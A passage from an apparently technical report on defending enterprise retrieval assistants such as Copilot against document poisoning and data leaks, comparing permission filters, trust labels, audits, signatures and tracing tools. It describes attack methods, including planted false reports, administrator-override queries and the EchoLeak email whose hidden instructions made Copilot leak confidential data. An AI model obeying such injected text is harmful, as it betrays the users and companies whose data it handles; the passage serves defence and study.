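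Separate indexes suit a shared drive less well, because every document there can have its own list of readers. A document meant for three of ten teams would need a copy in three indexes, and somebody would have to keep the copies consistent. Arceo and Narsing (2026) add in *Securing the Agent* that duplicating the whole system for each group makes a company's costs rise with the number of groups rather than with use.

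The alternative is one index with a permission check. If $D$ is the corpus and $P(u,d)$ is the access policy's decision on whether user $u$ may read document $d$, the user's permitted set is

$$D_u=\{d\in D:\;P(u,d)=\text{permit}\}.$$

The system can apply the check before or after it ranks the documents. For a question $q$, the two orders give

$$\text{before: } \text{Top}_k(q,D_u)\qquad\qquad \text{after: } \text{Top}_k(q,D)\cap D_u .$$

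Both return only permitted documents, but not always the same ones. Suppose Alice asks what the company plans for Whoville, and the system uses k = 3. The similarity scores below are invented.

| Document | Similarity | May Alice read it? | Check before ranking | Check after ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board paper on Whoville | 0.91 | no | never ranked | ranked 1st, removed |
| Draft redundancy plan | 0.88 | no | never ranked | ranked 2nd, removed |
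| Alice's memo | 0.86 | yes | passed to the model | ranked 3rd, passed to the model |
| Eve's report | 0.85 | yes | passed to the model | ranked 4th, left out |
| Jacket price list | 0.61 | yes | passed to the model | ranked 5th, left out |

If the system checks permissions before ranking, the model receives three documents. If it checks after ranking, the model receives only Alice's memo, because documents she can't read took the other two places.

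The missing results can also reveal information. If Alice can see that the system found one source instead of three, she can infer that two documents she isn't allowed to read are among the three best matches for her question. She might work out which district the secret plan concerns by asking about redundancies in one district after another. Bodea and colleagues list a related attack, membership inference, in which someone uses the system's responses to find out whether a particular item is in the corpus.

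Filtering after ranking also lets an attacker suppress answers. Eve could write several files that closely match Bob's likely question and share them with nobody. The files would fill the top-k results and the filter would then remove them, leaving Bob with nothing. If the system checks permissions before ranking, files that Bob can't read don't affect his results.

Checking permissions before or after ranking does not remove Eve's report for being false. Alice is allowed to read the report, so it belongs to her permitted set. When the check came after ranking, the report was left out only because it ranked fourth.

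### What happened when one tenant asked for another's documents

Arceo and Narsing, who work at Red Hat, tested permission checks in OGX, their open-source framework for AI applications. They created three "tenants" (groups that share one system but should not see one another's data): finance, engineering and legal. Each tenant had 100 synthetic documents, on partly overlapping subjects.

They then sent 300 queries in which a user from one tenant asked for another tenant's documents. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of these queries returned at least one forbidden passage, compared with none when the check was in place.

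Another 90 queries contained text meant to override the rules, such as a claim to come from an administrator. Without the check, 62% to 80% of them retrieved another tenant's data, and with it none did. Some of these queries might well have overridden the model's instructions, but the model had no forbidden text to reveal. This gives the check a large advantage over the classifiers in the previous section, which have to recognise each new wording.

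The high leakage rate is unsurprising, since a search engine that ranks by similarity would return engineering documents to anyone who asks for them. The zero leakage rate follows from the design as long as its assumptions hold. Arceo and Narsing assume that the login system identifies each user correctly, that a document's ownership never changes after indexing, and that the database applies its filters correctly. People frequently share and unshare files on a working drive, so the second assumption would often fail. Leaks in a real company are also likely to come from wrongly set permissions, which the experiment did not cover.

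The check took about 19 milliseconds, while the model took several seconds to write an answer. The check has to run on the server, because users could alter a program on their own computers to skip it. Arceo and Narsing's server-side version took about three seconds longer per answer than their client-side version, mainly because of how it called the search tool.

They also measured recall, the share of the right permitted passages that the user received, when a database can only filter after ranking. Recall fell steeply even though the system fetched five times as many passages as it needed, to make up for those it would remove.

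| Passages in the corpus | Recall in the top five |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

At 50,000 passages, the filter leaked nothing but retrieved almost none of the relevant passages. Recall fell in exact proportion to the growth of the corpus, which suggests that the synthetic data were close to a worst case. The loss on a real drive could be much smaller, and the problem is easy to avoid. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the filter during the search, which keep full recall at any corpus size.

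Permission checks also apply only to what the system retrieves. Arceo and Narsing warn that text from an earlier turn can stay in a conversation after the user has lost the right to see it. An agent may also call a tool with its own broad credentials instead of the user's, another case of the confused deputy problem.

### Building the separation into the embeddings

An ordinary permission filter requires the index to store who may read what, which is a problem for companies that keep their index with a cloud provider they don't fully trust. Several research groups have proposed transforming the embeddings so that the similarity search itself separates the data. Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) tested three published methods and a combination of two of them in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*.

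In a simple version, each access policy $p$ has a secret rotation $R_p$ and its own marker $a_p$, a list of numbers of length 1 that is perpendicular to every other policy's marker. The system rotates each embedding $e$, which also has length 1, and appends the marker multiplied by a constant $M$. It does the same to the user's question $e_q$, with the policy that the user belongs to. The similarity between the question and a stored passage is then

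$$\text{same policy: }\frac{e_q\cdot e+M^2}{1+M^2}\qquad\qquad \text{different policy: }\frac{R_pe_q\cdot R_{p'}e}{1+M^2}.$$

Both dot products lie between −1 and 1, so the left-hand numerator is at least $M^2-1$ and the right-hand numerator is at most 1. If $M^2>2$, every passage under the user's own policy therefore ranks above every passage under another policy, regardless of topic.

Nouyep and colleagues tested this kind of isolation on 3,600 medical documents under nine policies. With ordinary embeddings, every query returned at least one forbidden document, and about 86% of returned passages were forbidden. Picking passages at random would give 89%, so similarity offered almost no protection. With any of the transformations, no forbidden passages appeared. The share of relevant permitted documents in the top ten rose from 28% to 44%, because forbidden ones no longer took up places.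 An ordinary filter applied before ranking also achieved 44%.

The transformations did much less to keep the stored data secret. Nouyep and colleagues considered a user who works with the cloud provider and obtains pairs of original and transformed embeddings from a policy she has no right to use. She needed 200 to 400 pairs to undo the transformation well enough to reproduce at least 80% of the top-ten results, and 200 to 1,800 pairs to forge queries that worked under that policy.

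The transformation that kept the groups apart in searches also let the provider sort the stored passages by policy almost perfectly, without any pairs or keys. The provider could not do this with ordinary embeddings.

Obtaining the pairs requires collusion, and Nouyep and colleagues present their attack as a test of what protection remains after such a leak. They excluded malicious documents from their study, but under the formula, if Eve saves her report in the sales folder, the system gives it the sales policy's rotation and marker, so it gets the same bonus of $M^2$ as Alice's memo. A company that trusts whoever runs its database has little reason to choose this scheme over an ordinary filter.

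### An employee who may write to the folder

On most shared drives, the author of a document decides who may read it, so Eve gave Bob permission to read her report by sharing it. Read permissions help keep an author's documents confidential, but they do little to protect readers from harmful documents that an author shares with them.

Segregation would still have limited the damage, because if Eve could share files only within the sales division, her report couldn't affect the answers that manufacturing gets. But she needed to mislead only Bob, the sales director, and a saleswoman will usually have a legitimate way to send him a report.

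Only RoyChowdhury and colleagues have measured this on a commercial product, Copilot. Their SharePoint drive held 500 genuine documents on the attacked topic. They compared an attacker who could access all 500 with one who could access 250, and recorded how long Copilot took to switch to the false answer after the attacker added the malicious documents.

| Malicious documents | Attacker can access 500 | Attacker can access 250 |
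|---|---|---|
| 5 | 336 seconds | 587 seconds |
| 50 | 406 seconds | 615 seconds |

With five documents, halving the attacker's access delayed Copilot's false answer by about four minutes but didn't prevent it. That delay could help if someone were checking new files as they arrived, but it makes no difference to a quarterly decision. RoyChowdhury and colleagues don't explain the delay, which is puzzling because their attacker doesn't need to read other people's documents. They also give no margin of error, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

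Write permissions address Eve's route more directly. The company could keep official sales figures in a folder where only Alice and the finance department can save or change files, and have the assistant take sales figures only from there. To put this in Biba's terms, let $t(w)$ be how far the company trusts person $w$ on a subject, and $W(d)$ the set of people who can edit document $d$. The document's own trust level is that of the least trusted person who can change it:

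$$t(d)=\min_{w\in W(d)}t(w).$$

If a question needs a trust level of at least $t_{\min}$, the assistant should search only

$$\{d\in D_u:\;t(d)\ge t_{\min}\}.$$

Suppose the company gives Alice a level of 3 on sales figures and Eve a level of 1, and requires a level of 3 for Bob's question. The system excludes Eve's report before ranking, whether it contains a falsehood or instructions to Copilot. It also excludes Alice's memo if Eve can edit it, because the memo's level is then 1 too. Moving the memo to the protected folder restores its level to 3. A company that only marks Alice as a reliable author, without checking who can edit her files, would miss that Eve can change the memo.

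This rule would have stopped Eve, and it is the form of segregation best suited to defending against retrieval poisoning. But none of the studies here tested it on a working system, and it fails if Alice makes a mistake or Eve gets Alice's password.

### Labels that follow data into the answer

False figures can also get into a protected folder by accident. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe how one attack can lead to another. Bob, the executive sales director, asks Copilot about jacket sales, gets Eve's false figures and puts them in his own report. Eve can then delete hers, and the false figures remain in Bob's report. Biba's rule against writing to a more reliable level is meant to prevent this, but the drive has no way to trace Bob's figures to Eve.

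Information flow control could keep track of this by labelling the data, with each answer inheriting the labels of the passages retrieved for it. If $S$ is the set of passages, $c(d)$ the secrecy of a passage and $t(d)$ its trust level, a cautious rule for the answer $a$ is

$$c(a)=\max_{d\in S}c(d),\qquad t(a)=\min_{d\in S}t(d).$$

An answer that draws on a secret contract and a stranger's email would be both secret and untrusted, so the system should refuse to send it outside the company or save it in the folder of official figures.

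Nobody can yet reliably track which passages a model used for which sentence, so the rule has to count every passage in the prompt, even those the model ignored. Labels therefore spread quickly. If 10% of passages come from untrusted sources and the system retrieves five independently, about 41% of answers will carry the untrusted label. People may soon learn to ignore a warning that appears so often. RoyChowdhury and colleagues write that the work of managing labels has kept information flow control out of practical use even in ordinary software.

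### Outside email next to internal files

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed that data can leak when an assistant puts untrusted text and secrets in the same prompt. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) describes how his team at the security company Aim found it.

The attack started when someone outside the company sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email together with internal files. The email contained instructions that seemed to address the employee, so Microsoft's injection classifier didn't block them. Copilot followed them and put confidential details into its answer in a form that caused the employee's software to send them to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email.

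Copilot used only files and email that the employee was entitled to read, so no read permission failed. The harm came from combining private data from the files with malicious text from an email in a system that could send data out. Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and says that it had already caused similar leaks in a dozen products.

EchoLeak stole data rather than falsifying answers, so it mainly supports separating documents by trust to protect secrets. Ravia argues that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to draw on privileged data. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, similarly recommend never placing outside emails inline with internal documents. One of their suggestions is to put outside text between tags and tell the model to ignore any instructions there. This may stop some instructions, but in the Amazon team's tests, similar markers did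 nothing against false statements of fact.

A stricter design would run two searches with separate prompts, one on internal files and one on outside messages, and show the answers side by side. A malicious email could not make the model reveal anything from the files, because the model would never see both at once. But the assistant could no longer compare a customer's complaint with the contract, which is the kind of task people buy it for. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's fixes included options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts, and accept that this makes Copilot less useful.

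Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft said there was no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. Ravia says that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented it. Ravia's company sells protection against such attacks and advertises that protection in the same post, but the fix had to come from Microsoft.

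Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the same researchers, now at Cato Networks, announced three more flaws in December 2026. All three again let an outside email make Copilot leak data from the employee's own files, each by a different route. Microsoft had fixed them by mid-November, and Cato knew of no affected customers. Because data can leave by several routes, closing them one at a time is a weak strategy, and keeping outside text away from sensitive data looks better.

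Narrower read permissions also help here, because the attacker can steal only what the victim can read. An attack on an employee who can read only one team's files exposes less than an attack on an executive who can read everything.

### Wrong permissions, labelling work and missing documents

Segregation protects sensitive data only if access settings are correct. RoyChowdhury and colleagues note that access errors are very common in companies with thousands of employees. An assistant makes these errors more serious because a misplaced salary file that nobody would have found by chance can appear in an answer to a casual question.

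A corrected setting may not take effect at once, because the assistant searches an index that the system updates only at intervals. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe an owner who shares a confidential file by mistake and withdraws it before anyone opens it. If the system indexed the file before the withdrawal, Copilot may still use it. They did not time this case, but after they deleted a genuine document, Copilot kept using its contents for about 164 seconds. A system can avoid this delay by checking current permissions for every query instead of relying on the copy in the index.

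Labels can fail even when permissions work. In January 2026, Copilot Chat began summarising emails that users had labelled confidential, despite company rules meant to prevent this. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that a coding error affected the Sent and Drafts folders and that Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. Microsoft told Fox News that nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see (*Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*). If so, permissions limited the damage when the labels failed, which is a good reason to use both.

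Somebody also has to choose each label. Arceo and Narsing warn that access rules become harder to manage as the number of groups, roles and document types grows. Sensitivity is often clear from a document's type, such as a payroll file or a contract. Trust is harder to assign because it depends on the subject. For example, Eve may be the best source on customer complaints in North Whoville but a poor one on regional revenue.

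Separation can make poisoning easier in one respect. If a filter removes the documents Bob isn't permitted to read before ranking, a planted document that he can read ranks at least as high as it would in the whole corpus, because it may have fewer competitors. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, adding more correct documents was one of the most effective defences, whereas strict separation can leave fewer of them to retrieve. For example, if the finance department's ledger confirms Alice's figures but Bob's assistant can't read it, the assistant has one less document that contradicts Eve's. Nobody in these studies measured the size of this effect. A company can limit it by checking that people who make important decisions have access to at least two independent sources for the figures they use.

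Separating by trust also excludes honest documents. Suppose jacket sales really had collapsed, and Eve was the first to report it. An assistant that answers only from the official folder would keep telling Bob that sales were up until Alice updated her memo. The assistant could instead show reports like Eve's separately, with the author's name and a note that they are unconfirmed. Bob would then learn about the problem early, but he would have to check whether Eve was right.

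## Auditing the document repository

An audit can show a company whether Eve is right before Bob asks his question. Auditors examine the documents that the assistant draws on and correct or remove any that are wrong. Mandy's 2024 list recommended regular audits to look for unauthorised changes and malicious content.

The best argument for audits is that retrieval poisoning leaves the falsehood in a document that people can read. When someone poisons a model's training data, the effect is spread over billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can look up the ones responsible. Eve's report has a title, an author and a date, so the company can ask her where she got the figures. If it deletes the report, the assistant can go back to answering from Alice's memo without retraining.

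Auditors also have more time and better evidence than a filter, which has about a second and a handful of retrieved passages. If three of five retrieved reports make the same false claim, a filter can accept it because most of the reports agree. An auditor can spend an afternoon comparing all five with the finance department's ledger.

### What an audit checks

Some of the work is reading, and the rest is comparing records, which software can do for the whole corpus.

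- Permissions: who can add or change documents on each subject, and whether they still need to.
- Change history: who edited a document, when, and what they changed. An edit to Alice's memo by someone outside her team deserves a question. A new report by Eve looks normal.
- Provenance: whether each document has a known author and source. A sales figure with no link to the ledger is harder to defend than one with a link.
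- Duplicates: whether several near-copies support the same claim. Kumar and Sahaym tested a simple duplicate filter on retrieved passages, and it missed 34% to 79% of the poison in their four corpora. Once they deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's passages, it missed 99%.
- Contradictions: whether two documents give different values for the same fact. A million documents form about 500 billion pairs, so software first has to group them by subject.
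- The search index: whether it matches the files. It may still hold a deleted document, or an embedding that somebody has altered.

Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines* reports that data-leak prevention products scan documents and network traffic but cannot read embeddings. These products are therefore little help in auditing the index, and an auditor who opens only the files would miss a change made there.

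Eve wrote her plain report under her own name and with proper permission, so of these checks, only a search for contradictions has much chance of exposing it. Someone then has to find out which of the two conflicting documents is wrong.

### Five documents in a million

Few companies can afford to read everything, so auditors may read a random sample. If the corpus holds $N$ documents, $m$ of them poisoned, and the auditors read $n$, the chance that they read at least one poisoned document is

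$$\Pr(\text{at least one})=1-\frac{\binom{N-m}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}\approx 1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^m .$$

Suppose an attacker has planted 5 documents among 1,000,000, and the auditors read a random sample of 10,000. Each planted document has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all five are left out is about $0.99^5$, or 95.1%. The auditors therefore have about a 4.9% chance of reading at least one.

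To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of five planted documents in a corpus of one million, auditors would have to read about 45% of the corpus. At two minutes per document, that is 15,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. If the attacker planted only one document, as CorruptRAG does, they would have to read 95% of the corpus.

These figures also assume that the auditors recognise every poisoned document they read. If they recognise half of them, the sample of 10,000 has a 2.5% chance of exposing a planted document. Eve's report looks like any other quarterly report, so an auditor without the ledger could easily approve it.

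Random sampling is useful for estimating how common ordinary problems are, such as missing authors or outdated prices, but a clean sample is very weak evidence that nobody has planted anything.

### Choosing what to read

Poisoned documents can dominate the results for one question even when they are rare in the corpus. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) describes tests in which five documents aimed at a single query made up 0.10% to 0.14% of each of two collections. A hybrid retriever's ranking score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.465 to 0.183 on one collection and from 0.267 to 0.160 on the other. The tests did not measure the effect on answers, but they suggest that auditors should check which documents are retrieved for individual queries.

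*BiRD (2026)* describes a similar pattern. For each target query, the researchers combined 20 relevant clean documents with five poisoned ones and ranked them with three retrievers. The poisoned documents ranked together at the top. When a poisoned document was the query, the other poisoned documents again ranked close together. An auditor who finds one suspicious file should therefore use it as a query to look for others.

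A company can use this to decide what its auditors read. The numbers below are invented, and the example again assumes five planted documents in a corpus of a million.

| What the auditors read | Documents read | Chance of reading at least one planted document |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of the corpus | 10,000 | 4.9% |
| A random half of last month's 20,000 new or changed documents | 10,000 | 97% if all five arrived last month, 0% if none did |
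| The 10,000 documents that the system retrieves most often | 10,000 | depends on how often people ask the targeted question |
| The top ten results for 200 important questions | at most 2,000 | 100% if one of those questions retrieves a planted document |

Checking new documents works well if the company starts early and keeps doing it, because every planted document is new at some point. It doesn't catch documents planted before the first audit.

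Auditing the most frequently retrieved documents is less useful than it seems, because in many companies these would be documents like the holiday policy and the expenses form. Bob may ask about Whoville once a quarter, and Eve's report needs to appear only that one time for her attack to work.

Searching the repository with important questions takes the least reading and best matches how the attack works. Somebody has to list the questions on which the company bases costly decisions, run them through the retriever and compare the results with an independent record. The method fails if nobody thought of the attacker's question, or if the planted document ranks well only for a different wording. Auditors can reduce the second problem by trying several wordings of each question.

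### Scanning the whole corpus

Software can examine every document if it has a measure of what looks wrong. One candidate is Directional Relative Shift (DRS), which Xian, Wang and colleagues proposed in an unpublished 2025 paper, *Understanding Data Poisoning Attacks for RAG*. It is meant to identify documents whose embeddings differ from those of clean documents in unusual directions.

The geometric idea appears in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (2024). In the medical tests described there, questions were not very similar to the clean documents that the system retrieved for them. Poisoned documents stayed close to the questions, so their embeddings tended to be perpendicular to those of clean documents. The paper suggests using a distance that takes account of how the clean data vary, such as the Mahalanobis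 distance. If $\mu$ is the average clean embedding, $v_j$ a direction and $\lambda_j$ the variance of the clean embeddings along it, the distance of a document $x$ is given by

$$d(x)^2=\sum_j\frac{\bigl(v_j\cdot(x-\mu)\bigr)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Dividing by the variance gives more weight to shifts along directions in which clean documents differ little. A shift of 0.05 adds only 0.06 to the sum along a direction where clean documents have a standard deviation of 0.20, but it adds 25 where the standard deviation is 0.01. DRS concentrates on the directions with the least variance.

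In October 2026, Kumar and Sahaym retested DRS alongside their other filters. They used clean passages to find the low-variance directions, then used other clean passages to set a threshold that would flag about 1% of them.

| Corpus | Poisoned passages missed | Clean passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 70.0% | 3.5% |
| Legal | 81.6% | 12.8% |
| Financial | 83.3% | 9.4% |
| Natural Questions, poison with the question | 85.4% | 15.4% |
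| Natural Questions, poison without it | 93.0% | 16.4% |

On Natural Questions, DRS flagged clean passages at a higher rate than poisoned ones, so auditors would have done better to pick passages at random. The difference was slight when the poisoned passages contained the question (15.4% of clean passages and 14.6% of poisoned ones) but large when they didn't (16.4% and 7.0%). On the medical corpus, DRS was useful for choosing what to read. If the medical rates held for a million documents with five poisoned ones, DRS would flag about 35,000 clean documents and one or two poisoned ones. If its errors were independent, auditors who read everything it flagged would have an 83% chance of reading at least one poisoned document, compared with 16% for a random sample of the same size. But planted documents tend to resemble one another, so DRS might well catch all of them or none, and the chance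 could be as low as 30%.

That projection is uncertain because Kumar and Sahaym scored only retrieved passages, not whole corpora. They also wrote their own version of DRS and miscalibrated it at first. An earlier draft reported that DRS missed almost nothing on the medical corpus, but DRS had also flagged 94.5% of the clean passages. They had calibrated it on 199 documents, although each embedding had 384 dimensions. With so few documents, many directions appear to have no variation, and almost any new document looks extreme along them. A company that tries DRS needs at least several hundred clean documents and should check the false-positive rate on documents that it didn't use for calibration.

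*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) surveys other scans. One measures each document's distance from the average embedding of the corpus. Another looks for rare words, such as "exfiltration", and a third looks for documents that the system retrieves together unusually often. Results depend on the corpus. For example, "exfiltration" stands out in a cookery collection but not in a security team's files. The paper presents these scans as exploratory and recommends a change to the retriever as its main defence.

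### What a signature proves

A digital signature can detect tampering without any judgement about how a document looks. The signer computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. She then signs the hash with a private key that only she holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that she signed it and that the data haven't changed since.

VectorPin applies this to embeddings. Jascha Wanger of ThirdKey released it in 2026 with *VectorSmuggle*, a study of how an attacker with access to the indexing software could hide stolen data inside embeddings. The study covers six hiding techniques, all of which change the embedding and therefore invalidate its signature.

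The signed record, or pin, covers the source text, the encoder's name, the embedding, the signing key and the time. According to VectorPin's documentation, the software reports different kinds of failure separately, which helps an auditor decide what to do. If the encoder's name doesn't match, somebody may have upgraded the encoder, but if the embedding has changed since signing, the auditor should suspect tampering.

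Applied to the Whoville documents, the checks would give these results:

| What happens | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Someone alters the stored embedding of Alice's memo | embedding changed |
| Someone alters the memo's text after signing | source text differs |
| Someone signs a replacement with an unregistered key | unknown key |
| Eve edits the memo before the system indexes and signs it | valid |
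| Eve uploads her own false report in the normal way | valid |

The last two rows matter most for retrieval poisoning. According to its documentation, VectorPin offers no protection if an attacker changes the source document before the system creates the embedding, or if she has the private key. When Eve uploads her report, the indexing software embeds and signs a false text. The signature proves which software processed the report and that nobody has changed it since, but not that North Whoville's sales fell.

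Authors could also sign their documents digitally. If Alice signed her memo, Eve could not alter it unnoticed or pass off a report of her own as Alice's. An assistant could then take official figures only from documents signed by Alice or the finance department. This would enforce the trust rule from the previous section, but the assistant could still give wrong figures if Alice made a mistake or someone stole her key.

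A signature check has a great advantage over detectors because it has no threshold. It reliably exposes any change made after signing, as long as the keys are safe. Software can run it on all million documents, which largely removes the sampling problem for the index.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its documents

Once somebody knows that an answer is wrong, auditors have much less to search. Zou and colleagues doubted that this would be practical, because they thought checking retrieved texts by hand was slow, and an error can have many causes besides poisoning. Later researchers automated the search.

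*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, which starts when a user reports a question $q$ and a wrong answer $t$.

1. Retrieve the top-k passages for $q$.
2. Show a language model each passage with $q$ and $t$. Ask whether the passage tries to induce the answer $t$, regardless of whether $t$ is correct.
3. Mark each passage as poisoned if the model says yes and as benign if it says no.
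4. Exclude the poisoned passages and retrieve again, so that lower-ranked passages move up.
5. Stop when there are k benign passages, and remove the poisoned ones from the corpus.

The repetition matters because an attacker may have planted more than k passages. Removing only the first five would let the next five take their places.

The test used three datasets and three attacks, with five planted passages per question and k = 5. For each combination, the team collected 50 questions on which the attack had worked. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. Results stayed about the same with up to 40 planted passages per question. In adaptive tests, the attacker added a sentence claiming that the passage supported the correct answer, or inserted the correct answer itself. The maximum miss rate then rose to 4.7%.

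The team also asked the model which passages it had used for its answer. This missed 17% to 33% of PoisonedRAG's passages, so a model's own explanation is a poor substitute for tracing.

RAGForensics did much better than the filters because Bob's report of a wrong answer identifies the claim to look for. Relying on that report is also its main weakness, since Bob has to notice the error himself and a fluent summary of Eve's report would show no sign of it. The method also can't trace attacks that aim to cause random errors instead of a particular answer.

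A false report could lead RAGForensics to mark true documents as poisoned. Suppose Eve reports that Copilot's correct answer, based on Alice's memo, is wrong. RAGForensics does not check whether the answer is correct, so it would mark the memo as poisoned. To detect errors with other causes, Zhang and colleagues suggest removing the marked documents and asking the question again. If the model still gives the reported answer, they conclude that poisoning did not cause it. But without Alice's memo the model would probably give a different answer, and the check would seem to confirm that the memo was poisoned. Somebody should therefore verify the facts before the company deletes anything.

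RAGOrigin, by largely the same team, addresses the same task. In the example from *Who Taught the Lie* (2025), a system tells a user that Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI. The user reports the question and answer, and RAGOrigin identifies the texts responsible. Its evaluation covered 15 attacks, a much wider range than that of RAGForensics. Kumar and Sahaym found the target question in all 500 PoisonedRAG passages used in that evaluation and in none of 9,500 clean ones. RAGForensics' test passages also contained the target question, so neither result shows how well tracing works on poisoned passages that lack it. However, a method that analyzes the passages' claims should depend on the question less than a perplexity filter does.

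### Tracing without a reported error

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) proposes TRACE, a system that does not depend on a complaint. It runs after retrieval and before the model answers, looking for words that strongly influence the model and recur across the retrieved passages.

TRACE measures how much a small change to each token's embedding $x_i$ would change the probability of a fixed phrase $y$, "Yes, the answer is:". With $x_{1:n}$ as the whole text, the influence is

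$$\text{Influence}(x_i)=\bigl\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x_{1:n})\bigr\rVert_2 .$$

In the first phase, TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each passage, leaving out punctuation, very common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps those that appear in at least three or four of the five passages. In the second phase, it replaces the fixed phrase with each of the phrases it kept and measures influence again. If the same influential tokens recur in enough passages, it raises an alarm. The tokens it reports often include the attacker's answer, which gives an auditor a specific claim to check.

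With its most sensitive settings, TRACE detected over 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks for nearly all of the six models tested. False alarms fell below 10% with its strictest settings, so TRACE did not achieve both results at once. A compromise setting detected about 88% of attacks and flagged about 13% of clean sets, averaged over three models.

TRACE took about 1.2 seconds per question with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 9 seconds for RAGForensics, and detected at least as many attacks. But Chen and colleagues made that comparison at TRACE's most sensitive settings and reported no false-positive rates alongside it.

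Agreement among honest documents also causes false alarms. Chen and colleagues assembled 17 sets in which at least three clean passages supported the correct answer, and TRACE flagged 39% of them. Passages about a well-documented company policy could easily agree in the same way. But Eve's single report can't trigger an alarm by itself, because a phrase has to recur in several passages. TRACE seems best suited to the list of important questions, where auditors can look up each repeated claim and a false alarm takes a few minutes to check.

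### After the auditors delete a document

Copilot's index lags behind the files, so its answers can still draw on a poisoned document after someone deletes it. RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured how long this lasted, both for deleted files and for text they edited out of files.

| What they removed | Still used in text answers | Still used in new documents |
|---|---|---|
| False text, by editing the file | 74 seconds | 39 seconds |
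| The whole malicious file | 42 seconds | not observed |
| Genuine text, by editing the file | 183 seconds | 143 seconds |
| The whole genuine file | 164 seconds | not observed |

A delay of up to three minutes matters little for a quarterly decision, and Eve would have to time the deletion of her own report well to exploit it. But these measurements come from one product on a test drive in 2024. A system that rebuilds its index every night could keep serving the false information until the next rebuild.

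The delay can also mislead investigators. If they delete Eve's report and immediately ask Bob's question again, they may get the same false answer and start looking for a second planted document. In an example from the Copilot study, the answer after the deletion credited Eve's figures to Alice and linked to a missing file. An audit of the files still on the drive would have found nothing wrong. The company therefore needs to log deletions and keep copies of deleted files.

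A sensible clean-up would go in this order:

1. Save the document and its change history somewhere the assistant doesn't search.
2. Delete the whole file and remove its passages from the index, instead of waiting for the next update.
3. Ask the original question again, in several wordings, once the index is up to date.
4. Search for the false figures in documents that people have written since the poison arrived, such as Bob's own reports.
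5. Use the assistant's logs to find everyone who received the false answer, and tell them.

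## Human review of generated answers

A company can avoid much of this clean-up by catching false answers before anyone acts on them. Mandy recommended that people validate critical answers and that employees learn to read AI output sceptically. Bob, for example, would check Copilot's answer about Whoville before closing the region.

### The case for review

Bob has several advantages over a filter. He knows the business, so a 65% fall in fleece jacket sales over the winter quarter should surprise him. He can look outside the corpus by phoning Alice or opening the finance department's ledger, which Eve can't edit. He is also accountable for the decision, which gives him a reason to check.

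Research on people working with AI supports part of this case. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They compared performance using Hedges' g, which is roughly

$$g\approx\frac{\text{mean score of people using AI}-\text{mean score of the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}.$$

A g of 0.5 means that people using AI scored half a standard deviation higher on average. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone, with a g of 0.46 compared with the people. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone, with a g of −0.54.

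Two tasks from one of the studies they discuss show the difference:

| Share of correct answers | People alone | AI alone | People using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, Alice would be an excellent reviewer of answers about Whoville. Bob, who asked Copilot because he didn't know the figures, would be a weaker one.

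The same team found a similar pattern for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People using AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, and the team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

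Neither analysis covers sabotaged answers separately. These may be harder to catch than the averages suggest, because Bob has good reason to trust an assistant that is usually right, even on the one question Eve has targeted.

### Fluency, support and truth

Reviewing an answer can mean judging whether it reads well, whether the cited documents support it, or whether it is true. The table shows how an answer that accurately summarises Eve's report would do on each of these checks.

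| Check | What the reviewer needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer read well? | the answer | passes |
| Do its citations support it? | the answer and Eve's report | passes |
| Is it true? | a record that Eve couldn't change | fails |

Language models write fluently whether their sources are true or false, so Bob learns almost nothing from the first check. The second check catches answers that misstate their sources but, like an automated groundedness check, it passes an accurate summary of a false source. A company that requires "human review" without specifying which check it means will probably get the first, because it is the quickest.

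What Bob could notice also depends on what Copilot showed him. The attacks by RoyChowdhury and colleagues left him with fewer and fewer clues.

| What Eve did | What Bob saw | Clue that something was wrong |
|---|---|---|
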